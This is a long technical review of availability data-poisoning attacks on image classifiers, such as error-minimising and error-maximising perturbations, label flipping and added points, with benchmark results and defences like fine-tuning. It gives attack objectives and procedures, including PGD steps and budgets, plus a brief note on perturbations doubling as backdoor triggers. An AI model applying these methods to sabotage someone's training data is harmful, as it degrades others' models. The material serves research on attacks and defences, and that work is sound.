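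Not all delusive attacks work by adding features of another class. An error-minimising perturbation makes the surrogate more confident of the correct label, so relabelling the images with the surrogate's predictions would change almost nothing. Yet such perturbations reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.85% in the comparison by Fowl and colleagues. The random class patterns of Tao and colleagues use no surrogate and, being random, contain no features of another class. In both cases, the features that the network uses agree with the labels throughout training, but test accuracy falls because the test photographs lack those features.

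The accuracies are consistent with this difference. Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy. A network that has learned the wrong labels for real features should score lower, which fits the 6.25% result. The network trained on the random patterns scored 10.12%, as expected if it had learned nothing about real photographs.

### Poisoning by added points

Other availability attacks add new examples and leave the clean ones unchanged. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) add a point to an SVM's training set and adjust its position by gradient ascent. They calculate how a small movement of the point would change the trained SVM, move the point in the direction that raises the test error, and repeat. The point can end up far from any real example because it doesn't have to stay within a budget ε of an original.

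Results are weaker for deep networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) replaced the full inner training problem with a small number of training steps, and Fowl and colleagues report that the method did not work against deep networks. In 2022, Lu, Kamath and Yu presented attacks that typically add points equal to 3% of the clean set, and in 2023 they showed why that may be too few. Training settles only where the average gradient is zero, so at the parameters the attacker wants, the added points must cancel the gradient of all the clean data. If the gradient each added point can contribute is limited, training cannot settle at those parameters when the share of added points is below some minimum.

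By the earlier argument, if a learner makes the fewest possible training mistakes, adding examples equal in number to 3% of the clean set can raise its error on clean data by at most 3 percentage points. The limit is 6 percentage points for flipping 3% of the labels, because each flip removes a correct example as well as adding a wrong one.

Learners that average their data are easier to mislead with added points, but those points have to be extreme. One example is a learner in the two-Gaussian model that weights each feature by its mean. To reverse the means of the weak features with 3% added points, an attacker has to place those points about 0.69 from the clean mean in every weak feature. A delusive attacker, who shifts all the data, only has to move each point by 0.02 in every weak feature. With 30,000 features, the total displacement is about 119 times the noise in that direction for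 the added points, compared with 3.5 times for the delusive shift.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for models that predict a number instead of a class. The most damaging points can differ so much from clean data that they are easy to detect, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs more points with smaller changes. At the extreme, the attacker changes every training point very slightly, as in a delusive attack, although the attacker in this paper can also choose the labels.

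| | Delusive attack | Label flipping | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Features of any example, by at most ε | At most a share ρ of the labels | New examples, often with any features and label |
| Share of data affected | Usually all | From under 1% to over 70% in the cases above | Often about 3% |
| Accuracy in the two-Gaussian model, 30,000 weak features, ideal learner | 15.9% after reversal | 97.7% with 40% random flips, 77.7% with 10% chosen flips | At least 94.7% with 3% added |
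| What a human checker sees | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Often unusual examples |
| Relabelling by experts | No effect | Restores the clean data | Corrects labels but leaves the added features |
| Discarding suspects | Removes too little or everything | Works well against random flips | Works if the points are extreme |
| Certified voting | No guarantee if all data are perturbed | Guarantee against a few flips | Guarantee against a few points |

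## Threat models: what the attacker controls, knows and wants

Most experiments on delusive attacks make assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker perturbs every training example and knows its label, and the learner trains a network from scratch on only the perturbed data. In practice, attackers often control less, and learners have more options.

### How much of the data the attacker controls

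A modest number of clean examples undoes most of the damage. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a clean 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, resampled to keep the training set at its full size, and it reached a test accuracy of 88.56%. When they instead added the other 60% in perturbed form, accuracy was 88% to 90% in different runs. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with perturbations designed to work in both the coarse shapes and the fine detail of an image.

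| Share perturbed | Liu and colleagues, clean part alone | With the perturbed part | Cai and colleagues, clean part alone | With the perturbed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.83% | 92.33% | 94.01% | 94.79% |
| 50% | 87.69% | 89.73% | 92.42% | 92.28% |
| 60% | 84.21% | 88.43% | 89.77% | 90.11% |
| 80% | 80.04% | 83.10% | 84.30% | 84.66% |
| 90% | 68.78% | 74.81% | 82.64% | 82.93% |
| 100% | – | 12.77% | – | 9.41% |

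Liu and colleagues observe that accuracy drops sharply once the perturbed share of the training data exceeds 80%. But accuracy after training on the clean part alone drops at the same point, so the cause is a shortage of clean photographs rather than a stronger attack. Accuracy falls to the level of guessing somewhere between 90% and 100%. Neither paper reports results between those two shares, so it is unclear how few clean photographs would keep accuracy above guessing. The learner's training settings also matter a lot, since the same 5,000 clean photographs gave 68.78% accuracy in one paper and 82.64% in the other.

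With 90% of the data perturbed, the eight kinds of perturbation that Liu and colleagues tested left accuracy between 70% and 82%. Fowl and colleagues write that learners would do just as well if they identified and discarded the perturbed examples. This is roughly true of error-minimising perturbations. In Liu and colleagues' runs, adding examples perturbed this way to the clean tenth raised accuracy only from 69.36% to 70.37%. The claim is less true of Fowl and colleagues' own error-maximising perturbations, which raised it from 71.08% to 80.40%, possibly because the perturbed photographs contain real features of other classes and the clean examples help the network attach the right labels to those features.

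A learner who can find more clean data can recover lost accuracy without any special defence. Tao and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images that comes with many extra training images. Accuracy after standard training rose as they added more clean images.

### Why the clean examples still work

Liu and colleagues explain these results with an argument about gradients. Let ρ be the share of perturbed examples, $L_u$ the average loss on them and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean ones. Training follows the gradient of the combined loss $\rho L_u + (1-\rho)L_c$. After one small step of size γ, the clean loss changes by approximately

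$$\Delta L_c \approx -\gamma\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\rho\,\nabla L_u + (1-\rho)\,\nabla L_c\big]$$

Suppose the two gradients are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. The first term then vanishes and leaves

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\gamma\,(1-\rho)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

The network learns from the clean examples as it would without the perturbed ones, but more slowly. At ρ = 0.9, each step lowers the clean loss by a tenth as much as it would with clean data alone. Training takes thousands of steps, so this slowdown need not prevent learning.

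The argument assumes that the gradients from perturbed and clean examples are orthogonal throughout training. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. For the eight kinds of perturbation, it was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training. In the first pass through the data, it was above 0.99 for five of them and between −0.12 and 0.56 for the others. It was not close to zero for all eight until the tenth pass, when it was between −0.09 and 0.01. So the assumption fails early in training, when the perturbed examples mostly push the network in the same direction as clean ones. This may be why the perturbed examples add a few points of accuracy.

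Even a cosine close to zero can matter when most of the data are perturbed. If the two gradients have the same length and the cosine is $c$, the factor $1-\rho$ becomes $1-\rho+\rho c$. For $\rho = 0.9$ and $c = -0.09$, the factor is 0.019 instead of 0.1, so the perturbed examples would cancel about four fifths of the progress on the clean ones.

In practice the gradients probably differ in length. Once a network fits the perturbed examples, their loss and gradient are close to zero. That alone would let the clean examples determine the later stages of training, even if the gradients were not orthogonal. The measurements also come from networks trained entirely on perturbed data, and they compare each photograph with its own perturbed copy. They therefore do not directly test the argument, which is about mixtures of clean and perturbed data.

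### Perturbing a single class

How the attacker distributes the perturbed data matters more than its share of the training set. Cai and colleagues perturbed all the bird photographs in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training set, and left the other nine classes clean. Accuracy on clean bird photographs fell to nearly 0%, while the other classes were largely unaffected. When they instead perturbed 10% of the photographs from across the training set, overall accuracy was 94.79%.

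The perturbation works as a shortcut for this one class, so the network assigns clean birds to other classes. It rarely labels other images as birds. Liu and colleagues ran the same test with their own perturbations and also found high accuracy on the nine clean classes but almost random predictions for birds.

This is a weak availability attack because birds make up only a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy can fall by about ten points at most. It is much more useful to someone who wants to keep a model from learning one particular thing, such as a face.

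### What the attacker knows about the learner

An attacker rarely knows which network the learner will train. Fowl and colleagues computed error-maximising perturbations with a ResNet-18 and no knowledge of the learner's training settings. These perturbations reduced the accuracy of all five types of network tested to about chance or below. With half the perturbation budget, 4/255, accuracy ranged from 34% for MobileNetV2 to 53% for VGG19. The ResNet-18 reached 40%, so using the learner's architecture gave the attacker no particular advantage.

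Tao and colleagues used a VGG-16 as the surrogate and found that their attacks transferred well to VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with one exception: the random class patterns failed on DenseNet-121, as described earlier. Since these patterns are made without a surrogate, a poor match between surrogate and learner cannot explain the failure. Tao and colleagues suggest that networks differ in how much they tend to rely on simple cues, and that DenseNet-121 has little tendency to rely on random patterns.

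Some simple patterns do work against DenseNet-121. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the synthetic class patterns from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reduced its accuracy to 16.38%. Those patterns are made of uniform patches, and the budget was 8/255, which allows larger changes than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Tao and colleagues used. Either the type of pattern or the larger budget could explain the different result.

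Perturbations transfer less reliably to newer architectures. Cai and colleagues computed several kinds of perturbation with a ResNet-18 and tested them on Swin-T, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Swin-T's accuracy ranged from 15.52% for their own method to 49.79% for one called Transferable Unlearnable Examples, which had reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 13.41%.

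The details of training seem to matter less. When Cai and colleagues changed the learner's loss function, version of gradient descent and penalty on large parameters, accuracy under their attack stayed between 9% and 11%.

Some attackers do not need the learner's dataset. To attack CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The generator is a network that takes an image and produces a perturbation for it. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 9.98% test accuracy. Error-minimising perturbations transferred from CIFAR-100 in the same way left accuracy at 27.27%, and the generator of Liu, Wang and Gao left it at 94.28%, about the same as with clean data. That generator did transfer in the opposite direction. When trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 3.87%.

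An attacker may also get the data gradually. Fowl and colleagues point out that the error-minimising method of Huang and colleagues needs the whole training set at once, because it updates the surrogate and the perturbations together. A social media company, which receives photographs one at a time, could instead train a surrogate once, keep it fixed and perturb each photograph as it arrives.

The attacker may not know the learner's labels either. Someone who gives each person's photos in an album a different perturbation has no protection if the learner sorts them by age or location, since the perturbations no longer match the classes. In *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023), Jiaming Zhang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues instead group images that a surrogate model represents similarly and give each group its own perturbation, without using the learner's labels. This works to the extent that the learner's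 classes follow these groups. They use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, as one of the surrogates because it represents many kinds of images well.

### Learners that start from a pretrained model

Many learners download a network already trained on a large dataset, often ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and continue training it on their own data. This practice, called fine-tuning, weakens most delusive attacks.

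Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, compared the two kinds of learner on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 in both cases:

| Perturbation | New network | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Error-minimising, built to withstand adversarial training | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic class patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Generator of Liu, Wang and Gao | 13.25% | 23.17% |
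| BAIT (their own) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The pretrained network reached 84.10% accuracy on clean data, about ten points less than a new ResNet-18 usually does, but it kept most of its accuracy under several attacks. Li and colleagues then replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy on the perturbed data fell steadily. This is good evidence that the resistance comes from the pretrained parameters. A pretrained network already has features that separate cats from trucks, so it can fit the training data without learning the perturbations.

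An obvious remedy is to give the attacker a pretrained surrogate. For error-minimising perturbations this barely helped, and the learner still reached 59.84%. BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) changes the attacker's objective as well. It gives each class one perturbation and alternates between two steps:

1. The surrogate trains on photographs that contain the perturbation of their own class, with the correct labels.
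2. The attacker adds the truck perturbation to a photograph of a cat, for example, and adjusts the perturbation so that the surrogate classifies the photograph as a truck.

The perturbation must therefore outweigh what a pretrained network recognises in the picture. The mismatched photographs are used only in this calculation. In the data the learner receives, trucks have the truck perturbation and the label "truck". The attacker starts with pairs of classes that the surrogate easily confuses, continues with random pairs and ends with the least similar ones. Stopping after the easy pairs left the learner at 23.68% test accuracy, compared with 14.40% for the full sequence.

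BAIT is less complete on harder data. On CIFAR-100, it reduced a pretrained ResNet-18 from 55.73% to 20.77%, where guessing would give 1%.

Some learners freeze part of the pretrained network so that training cannot change it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of frozen layers affects attacks on a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers. For perturbations generated by an autoregressive process, which calculates each pixel from its neighbours, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.41% with the last two blocks frozen and 79.27% with the first two frozen. The other four attacks tested also did less damage when the early blocks were frozen.

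Wang and colleagues found that the frozen early layers produced almost the same output for a clean photograph and its perturbed copy. They argue that these layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, while the perturbations consist mostly of finer detail. Freezing also prevents the early layers from adapting to detect the perturbation.

In one study, the attack did more damage when the attacker knew the learner's exact pretrained parameters. Accuracy fell to 28% when the surrogate started from the same ImageNet parameters as the learner, but was at least 45% when the learner used a different set of pretrained parameters. The method proposed in the same study makes the perturbed photographs resemble natural ones in the early layers of a reference network. It reduced accuracy to 32.96% for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers, while the most effective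 of seven other methods reduced it to 46.88%.

CLIP is the most resistant learner in these papers. Without any training on CIFAR-10, the version that Cai and colleagues used classified 79.21% of the test photographs correctly. When they fine-tuned its last layers on the training set, accuracy rose to 90.52% with clean photographs, 90.19% with error-minimising perturbations and 86.24% with their own perturbations, the most harmful of the six kinds they tested. The perturbed data thus improved the model by 7 to 11 points, so the term "unlearnable" does not fit well here.

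### Learning without human labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the data. In one version, the learner rotates each photograph by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and the network predicts the angle. Doing this well normally requires recognising objects, so the network's internal features are useful for later tasks. Label flipping cannot affect this kind of training, because there are no human labels to change.

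Delusive attacks still work. Tao and colleagues perturbed the training data for the rotation task, then used the network's features to train a simple classifier on clean, correctly labelled photographs. The features were poor. Adversarial training on the rotation task recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Such an attack could succeed by adding the same faint pattern to every photograph. When the learner turns a photograph, the pattern turns with it and reveals the angle, so the network can find the angle without recognising the object.

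In contrastive learning, the learner makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and different photographs differently. Hao He, Kaiwen Zha and Dina Katabi (2023) developed an attack on this method in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*. Their perturbations lower the contrastive loss, much as error-minimising perturbations lower the classification loss. The perturbations greatly reduced the quality of the learned features and also harmed ordinary supervised training.

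### Saboteurs and data owners

The attacker may be a saboteur or an owner protecting data, and some of the results above count as a success for only one of them. As an example of alleged sabotage, Tao and colleagues mention an accusation that the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competitors' products. The company denied the accusation.

With 90% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, Cai and colleagues' network scored 82.93%. That is a failure for a saboteur, because the model still works, but a success for an owner who wants the perturbed photographs to be useless for training. Without those 45,000 photographs the network would have scored 82.64%, so they added only 0.29 percentage points. Liu and colleagues define success as the owner does. In their view, a model trained on 30% clean and 70% protected data should perform as if it had been trained on only the clean 30%.

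By the same standard, accuracy below random guessing is not ideal for the owner, because the model has still learned something. Papers disagree on the goal. Liu and colleagues list some that aim for the accuracy of random guessing and others that aim for the lowest accuracy possible.

Owners also differ in how much data they control. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that perturbs all its users' photographs before displaying them, which would protect the users and keep competitors from training on the company's data. A single user controls only their own photographs, but the experiment with birds suggests that this can be enough if the model treats each person as a class.

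Fowl and colleagues tested this case on WebFace, a face recognition dataset. They perturbed only the photographs of the people to be protected, with a budget of 8/255. The model recognised those people 8% of the time, compared with 86% without perturbations and 16% with the error-minimising perturbations of Huang and colleagues. However, the surrogate was a face recognition model already trained on WebFace, and an ordinary user might not have such a model. The learner in the test also had no clean photographs of the protected people, whereas most adults have years of unperturbed photographs online. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may have collected data before the protection began.

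Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022). Once others have saved a published photograph, the owner can no longer change the perturbation in their copies, and the learner can keep the photograph until better training methods appear. If the protection tool is public, the learner can also use it to produce perturbed photographs and train a model to cope with them. The owner therefore has to choose a perturbation that defeats every future learner, because a single success is enough to undo the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two face-protection tools, Fawkes and LowKey, whose perturbations differ from the ones described here, but the argument applies to any perturbation that the owner cannot revise.

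The results for pretrained models support this objection and suggest that the learner doesn't have to wait. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were already common when Huang and colleagues published their method in 2021, and starting from one when training on their perturbed data raises accuracy from about 16% to 62%.

Liu and colleagues concede that models will always have some way to learn from protected images, because the images must keep their visible content. They still consider protection a practical success if it forces the learner to spend extra compute on adversarial training and the learner still cannot recover full accuracy. This argument is reasonable if adversarial training is the learner's only option, but less convincing if the learner can download a pretrained network, since fine-tuning usually takes less compute than training from scratch. BAIT does better against such learners,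 but it cannot protect photographs that their owners published before it existed.

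## Attacks computed with a trained deep network

An attacker cannot calculate exactly how a perturbation will change a deep network's training, so practical attacks use an easier calculation instead. Some attacks simulate a simplified version of the learner's training. Others ignore that training and change the photographs to raise or lower the loss of a surrogate network. In most comparisons, the second kind has reduced test accuracy about as much as the first, or more.

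### Approximating the learner's training

Feng and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that takes an image and produces an output of the same size, to generate a perturbation $g_\xi(x)$ for each photograph $x$. They train it against an imaginary learner, a classifier with parameters θ. One training step of size γ on a perturbed photograph changes the classifier's parameters to

$$\theta' = \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x + g_\xi(x)), y\big)$$

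The attacker then adjusts ξ to raise $\ell(f_{\theta'}(x), y)$, the loss of the updated classifier on the clean photograph. The perturbation affects this loss through only one training step, so the gradient of the loss with respect to ξ is fairly easy to compute.

For stability, Feng and colleagues update the two networks in separate phases rather than alternating between them at every step. They first keep the autoencoder fixed while a new classifier trains on perturbed photographs, storing the classifier's parameters along the way. They then use each stored set of parameters to improve the autoencoder, and start again with a new classifier.

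Tao and colleagues measured 7,412 minutes for this attack, almost all of it spent training the autoencoder, which then perturbed the whole CIFAR-10 training set in 0.4 minutes. Their own attack with a fixed surrogate took 38.5 minutes in total and did almost the same damage, lowering a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 15.70%, compared with 15.76% for the autoencoder. Looking one training step ahead may be a poor guide to the result of thousands of steps.

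Gradient alignment, an earlier attack by Fowl and colleagues, also approximates the two-level problem. The attacker chooses perturbations so that the gradient of the training loss points in a direction that harms the model. The attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 53.67%.

Yuan and Wu (2021) replaced the training run with a formula in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. For infinitely wide networks that train by gradient descent on the squared error, theorists can write down the average prediction after any amount of training:

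$$\hat f(x) = k(x, X')\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\gamma K s}\big)\,Y$$

Here $X'$ is the perturbed training set, $Y$ contains its labels, γ is the learning rate and $s$ is the training time. The kernel $k$ measures how strongly a training step on one photograph changes the prediction for another, and the matrix $K$ contains the value of $k$ for every pair of training photographs. With a single training photograph $x'$ with label $y$ and very long training, the formula reduces to $y\,k(x, x')/k(x', x')$.

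Because the perturbations appear directly in this formula, the attacker can use gradient ascent to raise the loss of $\hat f$ on clean photographs without training a network. The computation is heavy, since the matrix has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10.

The formula describes an idealised network, but the attack also works on real ones. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 23.11% and a two-layer network's from 56.15% to 39.34%. The ResNet-18 lost 84% of its accuracy above chance, and the two-layer network lost 36%. Yet Zhu and colleagues had computed the perturbations for simple fully connected networks, which are more like the two-layer network than the ResNet-18. The attack's success therefore cannot be due mainly to modelling the learner's training accurately.

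Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, call the neural tangent generalization attack the first clean-label attack of this kind that needs no knowledge of the learner's model. This is debatable, since Feng and colleagues reported in 2019 that their perturbations still worked when the learner used a different classifier. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also found that several newer attacks protect data better.

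Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) returned to a generator network similar to an autoencoder. They treat the two-level problem as a game and look for its equilibrium with a method that uses only first derivatives, which avoids the huge matrix of second derivatives. Their generator reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.04% in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, and it transferred to other architectures better than the other attacks in this table:

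| Learner | Clean data | Yuan and Wu | Liu, Wang and Gao | Error-maximising | Error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 23.11% | 12.04% | 11.21% | 24.17% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 90.92% | 43.55% | 17.72% | 24.21% | 27.35% |
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional network) | 80.68% | 44.06% | 13.30% | 31.38% | 26.30% |
| Three-layer network | 62.12% | 44.81% | 16.97% | 61.03% | 28.54% |
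| Two-layer network | 56.15% | 39.34% | 22.08% | 55.78% | 32.50% |

As described earlier, this generator failed to transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, where the 2026 generator of Cai and colleagues succeeded.

### Raising the loss of a fixed surrogate

Fowl and colleagues drop the two-level problem altogether. They train a surrogate on clean photographs, fix its parameters at $\theta^*$, and use PGD to turn every training photograph into an adversarial example. The untargeted version raises the loss on the correct label:

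$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta), y\big)$$

The class-targeted version lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta), g(y)\big)$$

The function $g$ assigns each class another class as its target, and no two classes share a target. For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues chose the class three places further down the list, so the target for cats was frog and the target for frogs was truck. In both versions the photographs keep their correct labels.

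Preetum Nakkiran had already mentioned this kind of poisoning in 2019 but had not explored it further. Tao and colleagues developed the targeted version at the same time as Fowl and colleagues and called it P1, the first in their numbered series of attacks.

With a budget of 8/255 and 250 PGD steps, the untargeted attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, and the class-targeted attack lowered it to 7.25%. With half the budget, the class-targeted attack lowered accuracy to 23.79%, but the untargeted attack lowered it only to 40.14%.

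The surrogate has to rely on features that small changes can reverse. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, the learner still reached 81.79% accuracy. The surrogate's architecture matters less. Perturbations from five types of surrogate left a ResNet-18 with an accuracy between 6.25% and 18.53%.

#### Why targeting matters on ImageNet

On the full ImageNet dataset, with its 1,000 classes, the two versions differ enormously:

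| Budget | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.56% | 66.56% |
| 4/255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| 8/255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

Fowl and colleagues suggest that an untargeted search pushes photographs towards a small number of classes. For example, if adding ostrich features is the easiest way to raise the surrogate's loss on photographs from a hundred classes, those features will occur with a hundred different labels in the perturbed data. They then help little in predicting the label, so the learner's network can ignore them and learn from the rest of the picture.

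The class-targeted attack prevents this by adding ostrich features to only one class, such as hens, so that these features predict the label "hen" very well in the training data.

Two other observations fit this hypothesis. On CIFAR-10 at the full budget, targeting gave no advantage, and Fowl and colleagues show an untargeted attack that spread the photographs over many classes. They also found that the untargeted attack depends on the random starting point of the perturbations, which influences the class each photograph moves towards. Some sets of untargeted perturbations did much less damage than others, and the published figures come from one of the more damaging sets.

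#### Why an earlier test found no damage

Huang and colleagues tried error-maximising perturbations earlier in 2021 and concluded that these could not stop a network from learning when each photograph had its own perturbation. Their attack used 20 PGD steps on a trained ResNet-18, with the same budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues attribute the different result to the number of steps.

Experiments by Fowl and colleagues support this explanation. A ResNet-18 trained on images perturbed with a single large step reached 76.35% accuracy. Accuracy was 16.53% with 50 PGD steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. A surrogate usually misclassifies a photograph after a few steps, which is enough for an attack on a trained model. Further steps keep raising the loss and presumably add more features of the wrong class that other networks can learn.

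Still, the step count may not explain everything. Fowl and colleagues did not test 20 steps, and it would be surprising if accuracy fell from nearly normal to 16.53% between 20 and 50 steps if nothing else changed. Their PGD also applied random changes such as crops to the photographs during the search, so that the perturbations would survive the learner's data augmentation. This seems to have contributed little, since leaving it out raised accuracy by less than one point in a related test. An unlucky starting point could have weakened Huang and colleagues' untargeted perturbations.

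*Self-Ensemble Protection* (Sizhe Chen and colleagues, 2022) later improved on the single fixed surrogate by saving copies of the surrogate at several points during its training and computing the perturbations against all of them. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 8.94% and took 7.4 hours, while the class-targeted attack reduced it to 19.11% and took 11.2 hours.

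### Lowering the loss while the surrogate trains

Huang and colleagues make the photographs easier for the surrogate, so that its loss is close to zero. They reason that a network learns mainly from examples on which it still makes errors. If a photograph produces almost no loss, the network finds nothing left to learn from it. The attacker solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

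Adversarial training has a maximum where this formula has its inner minimum. Here the perturbations and the surrogate work towards the same goal. For CIFAR-10 with a separate perturbation for each photograph, the procedure is:

1. Start with a new surrogate and an initial perturbation for every photograph.
2. Train the surrogate for ten steps on the perturbed photographs.
3. Go through the whole training set and update each perturbation with 20 PGD steps that lower the surrogate's loss. Each step changes a colour value by a tenth of the budget.
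4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed photographs. If it is 1% or more, return to step 2.

The attacker publishes the data with the final perturbations added and discards the surrogate. A ResNet-18 trained on these data reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test photographs, compared with 94.77% after training on clean data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70.96% to 14.81%. Computing the perturbations took about 60% as long as training a model in the usual way.

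#### Why the surrogate has to keep changing

Tao and colleagues tested P2, a simpler version that lowers the loss of a fixed surrogate already trained on clean data. It uses the same budget and 100 PGD steps. The learner's ResNet-18 still reached 61.35% test accuracy, more than 40 points above the result of Huang and colleagues.

So a low loss on a trained surrogate is not enough to make an attack effective. A trained surrogate already recognises most cats, and altering cat photographs to lower its loss further mostly strengthens the features it associates with cats. Clean photographs contain weaker versions of the same features, so a network that learns them can still classify many test photographs correctly. The strengthening attack in the two-Gaussian model did limited damage for a similar reason.

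In the first round, the surrogate is nearly untrained and cannot yet recognise a cat, so the attacker finds perturbations that merely happen to make it output the correct label. The surrogate then trains on the perturbed photographs and begins to associate the perturbations with the labels. The next perturbations use that association and strengthen it. This feedback can produce patterns that predict the label without resembling anything in a clean photograph. The learner's network also starts untrained, so it can pick up these patterns before it learns to recognise animals and vehicles.

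Huang and colleagues therefore limit the surrogate's training between updates. If it trained for long on weakly perturbed photographs, it would learn the real features, and the procedure would resemble P2.

Perturbations can lower the loss of even an untrained network. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) perturbed test photographs to make models classify them correctly. Perturbations within a budget of 8/255 raised the accuracy of an untrained fully connected network from 8.56% to 99.56%. An untrained VGG-16 reached only 57.25%.

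Liu and colleagues found evidence that the learner's network picks up the association. They took perturbations from the training set and added them at random to clean test photographs. Networks trained on error-minimising perturbations often predicted the class that the perturbation came from, whatever the photograph showed.

The two teams used different surrogates and numbers of PGD steps, so the comparison between P2 and the alternating procedure does not isolate the effect of alternation. But the gap in results is large, and alternation is the main difference between the methods.

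An attack that directly minimises training gradients can also fail. TensorClog (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) perturbs photographs so that they produce almost no gradient during training. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, it left a ResNet-18 with 84.24% accuracy, only six percentage points below the result for random noise. This casts doubt on the explanation that error-minimising perturbations work by leaving the network nothing to learn.

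### One perturbation for each class

Tao and colleagues also computed class-wise versions of both of their attacks. For each class $c$, the attacker looks for one perturbation that works on many photographs at once:

$$\xi_c = \arg\min_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x+\xi), t_c)\big]$$

The target $t_c$ is a class other than $c$ in P3, as in P1, and $c$ itself in P4, as in P2. The attacker then adds $\xi_c$ to every training photograph of class $c$.

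| | Separate perturbation for each photograph | One perturbation per class |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a wrong class | 15.70% (P1) | 9.40% (P3) |
| Towards the correct class | 61.35% (P2) | 13.58% (P4) |

Sharing the perturbation improved P2 by nearly 48 points, although its objective and the surrogate stayed the same. The same pattern appears in all 5,000 training photographs of a class and in no others, so it is very easy to learn. It no longer matters much whether the pattern resembles the correct class or a wrong one. Even the random class patterns, which need no surrogate, reduced accuracy to 10.12%.

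A surrogate is still useful because it makes the patterns harder to remove. When the learner added random noise to the training photographs, accuracy rose to 27.56% under the random patterns, but only to 10.52% under P3 and 14.37% under P4.

Huang and colleagues found another weakness of random class patterns, which is that a learner who stops training early can avoid much of the damage. The network first learns something about the real photographs and loses most of its accuracy only after about 15 passes through the data. Accuracy peaked at about 50% during training with class-wise error-maximising perturbations and stayed below 23% throughout with error-minimising ones.

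But the learner needs clean validation photographs to stop training at the right time, because photographs held out from the training set also contain the class patterns.

The class-wise version of Huang and colleagues' attack builds up one perturbation for each class, taking one PGD step per photograph. Taking only one step prevents the perturbation from fitting a single photograph too closely. A fifth of the training set is enough to compute the perturbations, and doing so takes about 10% of the time needed to train a model. The attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42% on CIFAR-10 and 3.95% on CIFAR-100.

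The perturbation can lower accuracy even when it covers only part of the picture. Huang and colleagues placed a 16 × 16 patch of perturbation, a quarter of the area of a CIFAR-10 photograph, at a random position in each training photograph, and test accuracy was 19.19%. With an 8 × 8 patch, it was 87.23%.

Class-wise perturbations are easier to discover, because averaging all 5,000 photographs of a class blurs their contents but leaves the shared perturbation at full strength. An attacker can make discovery harder by preparing two perturbations per class and choosing one at random for each photograph. In a test by Huang and colleagues, this weakened the attack, raising the learner's accuracy from 16.42% to 25.41%.

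A class-wise perturbation can also act as a backdoor trigger. Huang and colleagues added the perturbation of one class to clean test photographs of other classes and measured how often the network predicted the first class. For error-maximising perturbations, the rate exceeded 75% when only 20% of the training photographs were perturbed. Random and error-minimising perturbations had to be in at least 80% of the training photographs to reach a similar rate.

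### Why the same attack has different scores

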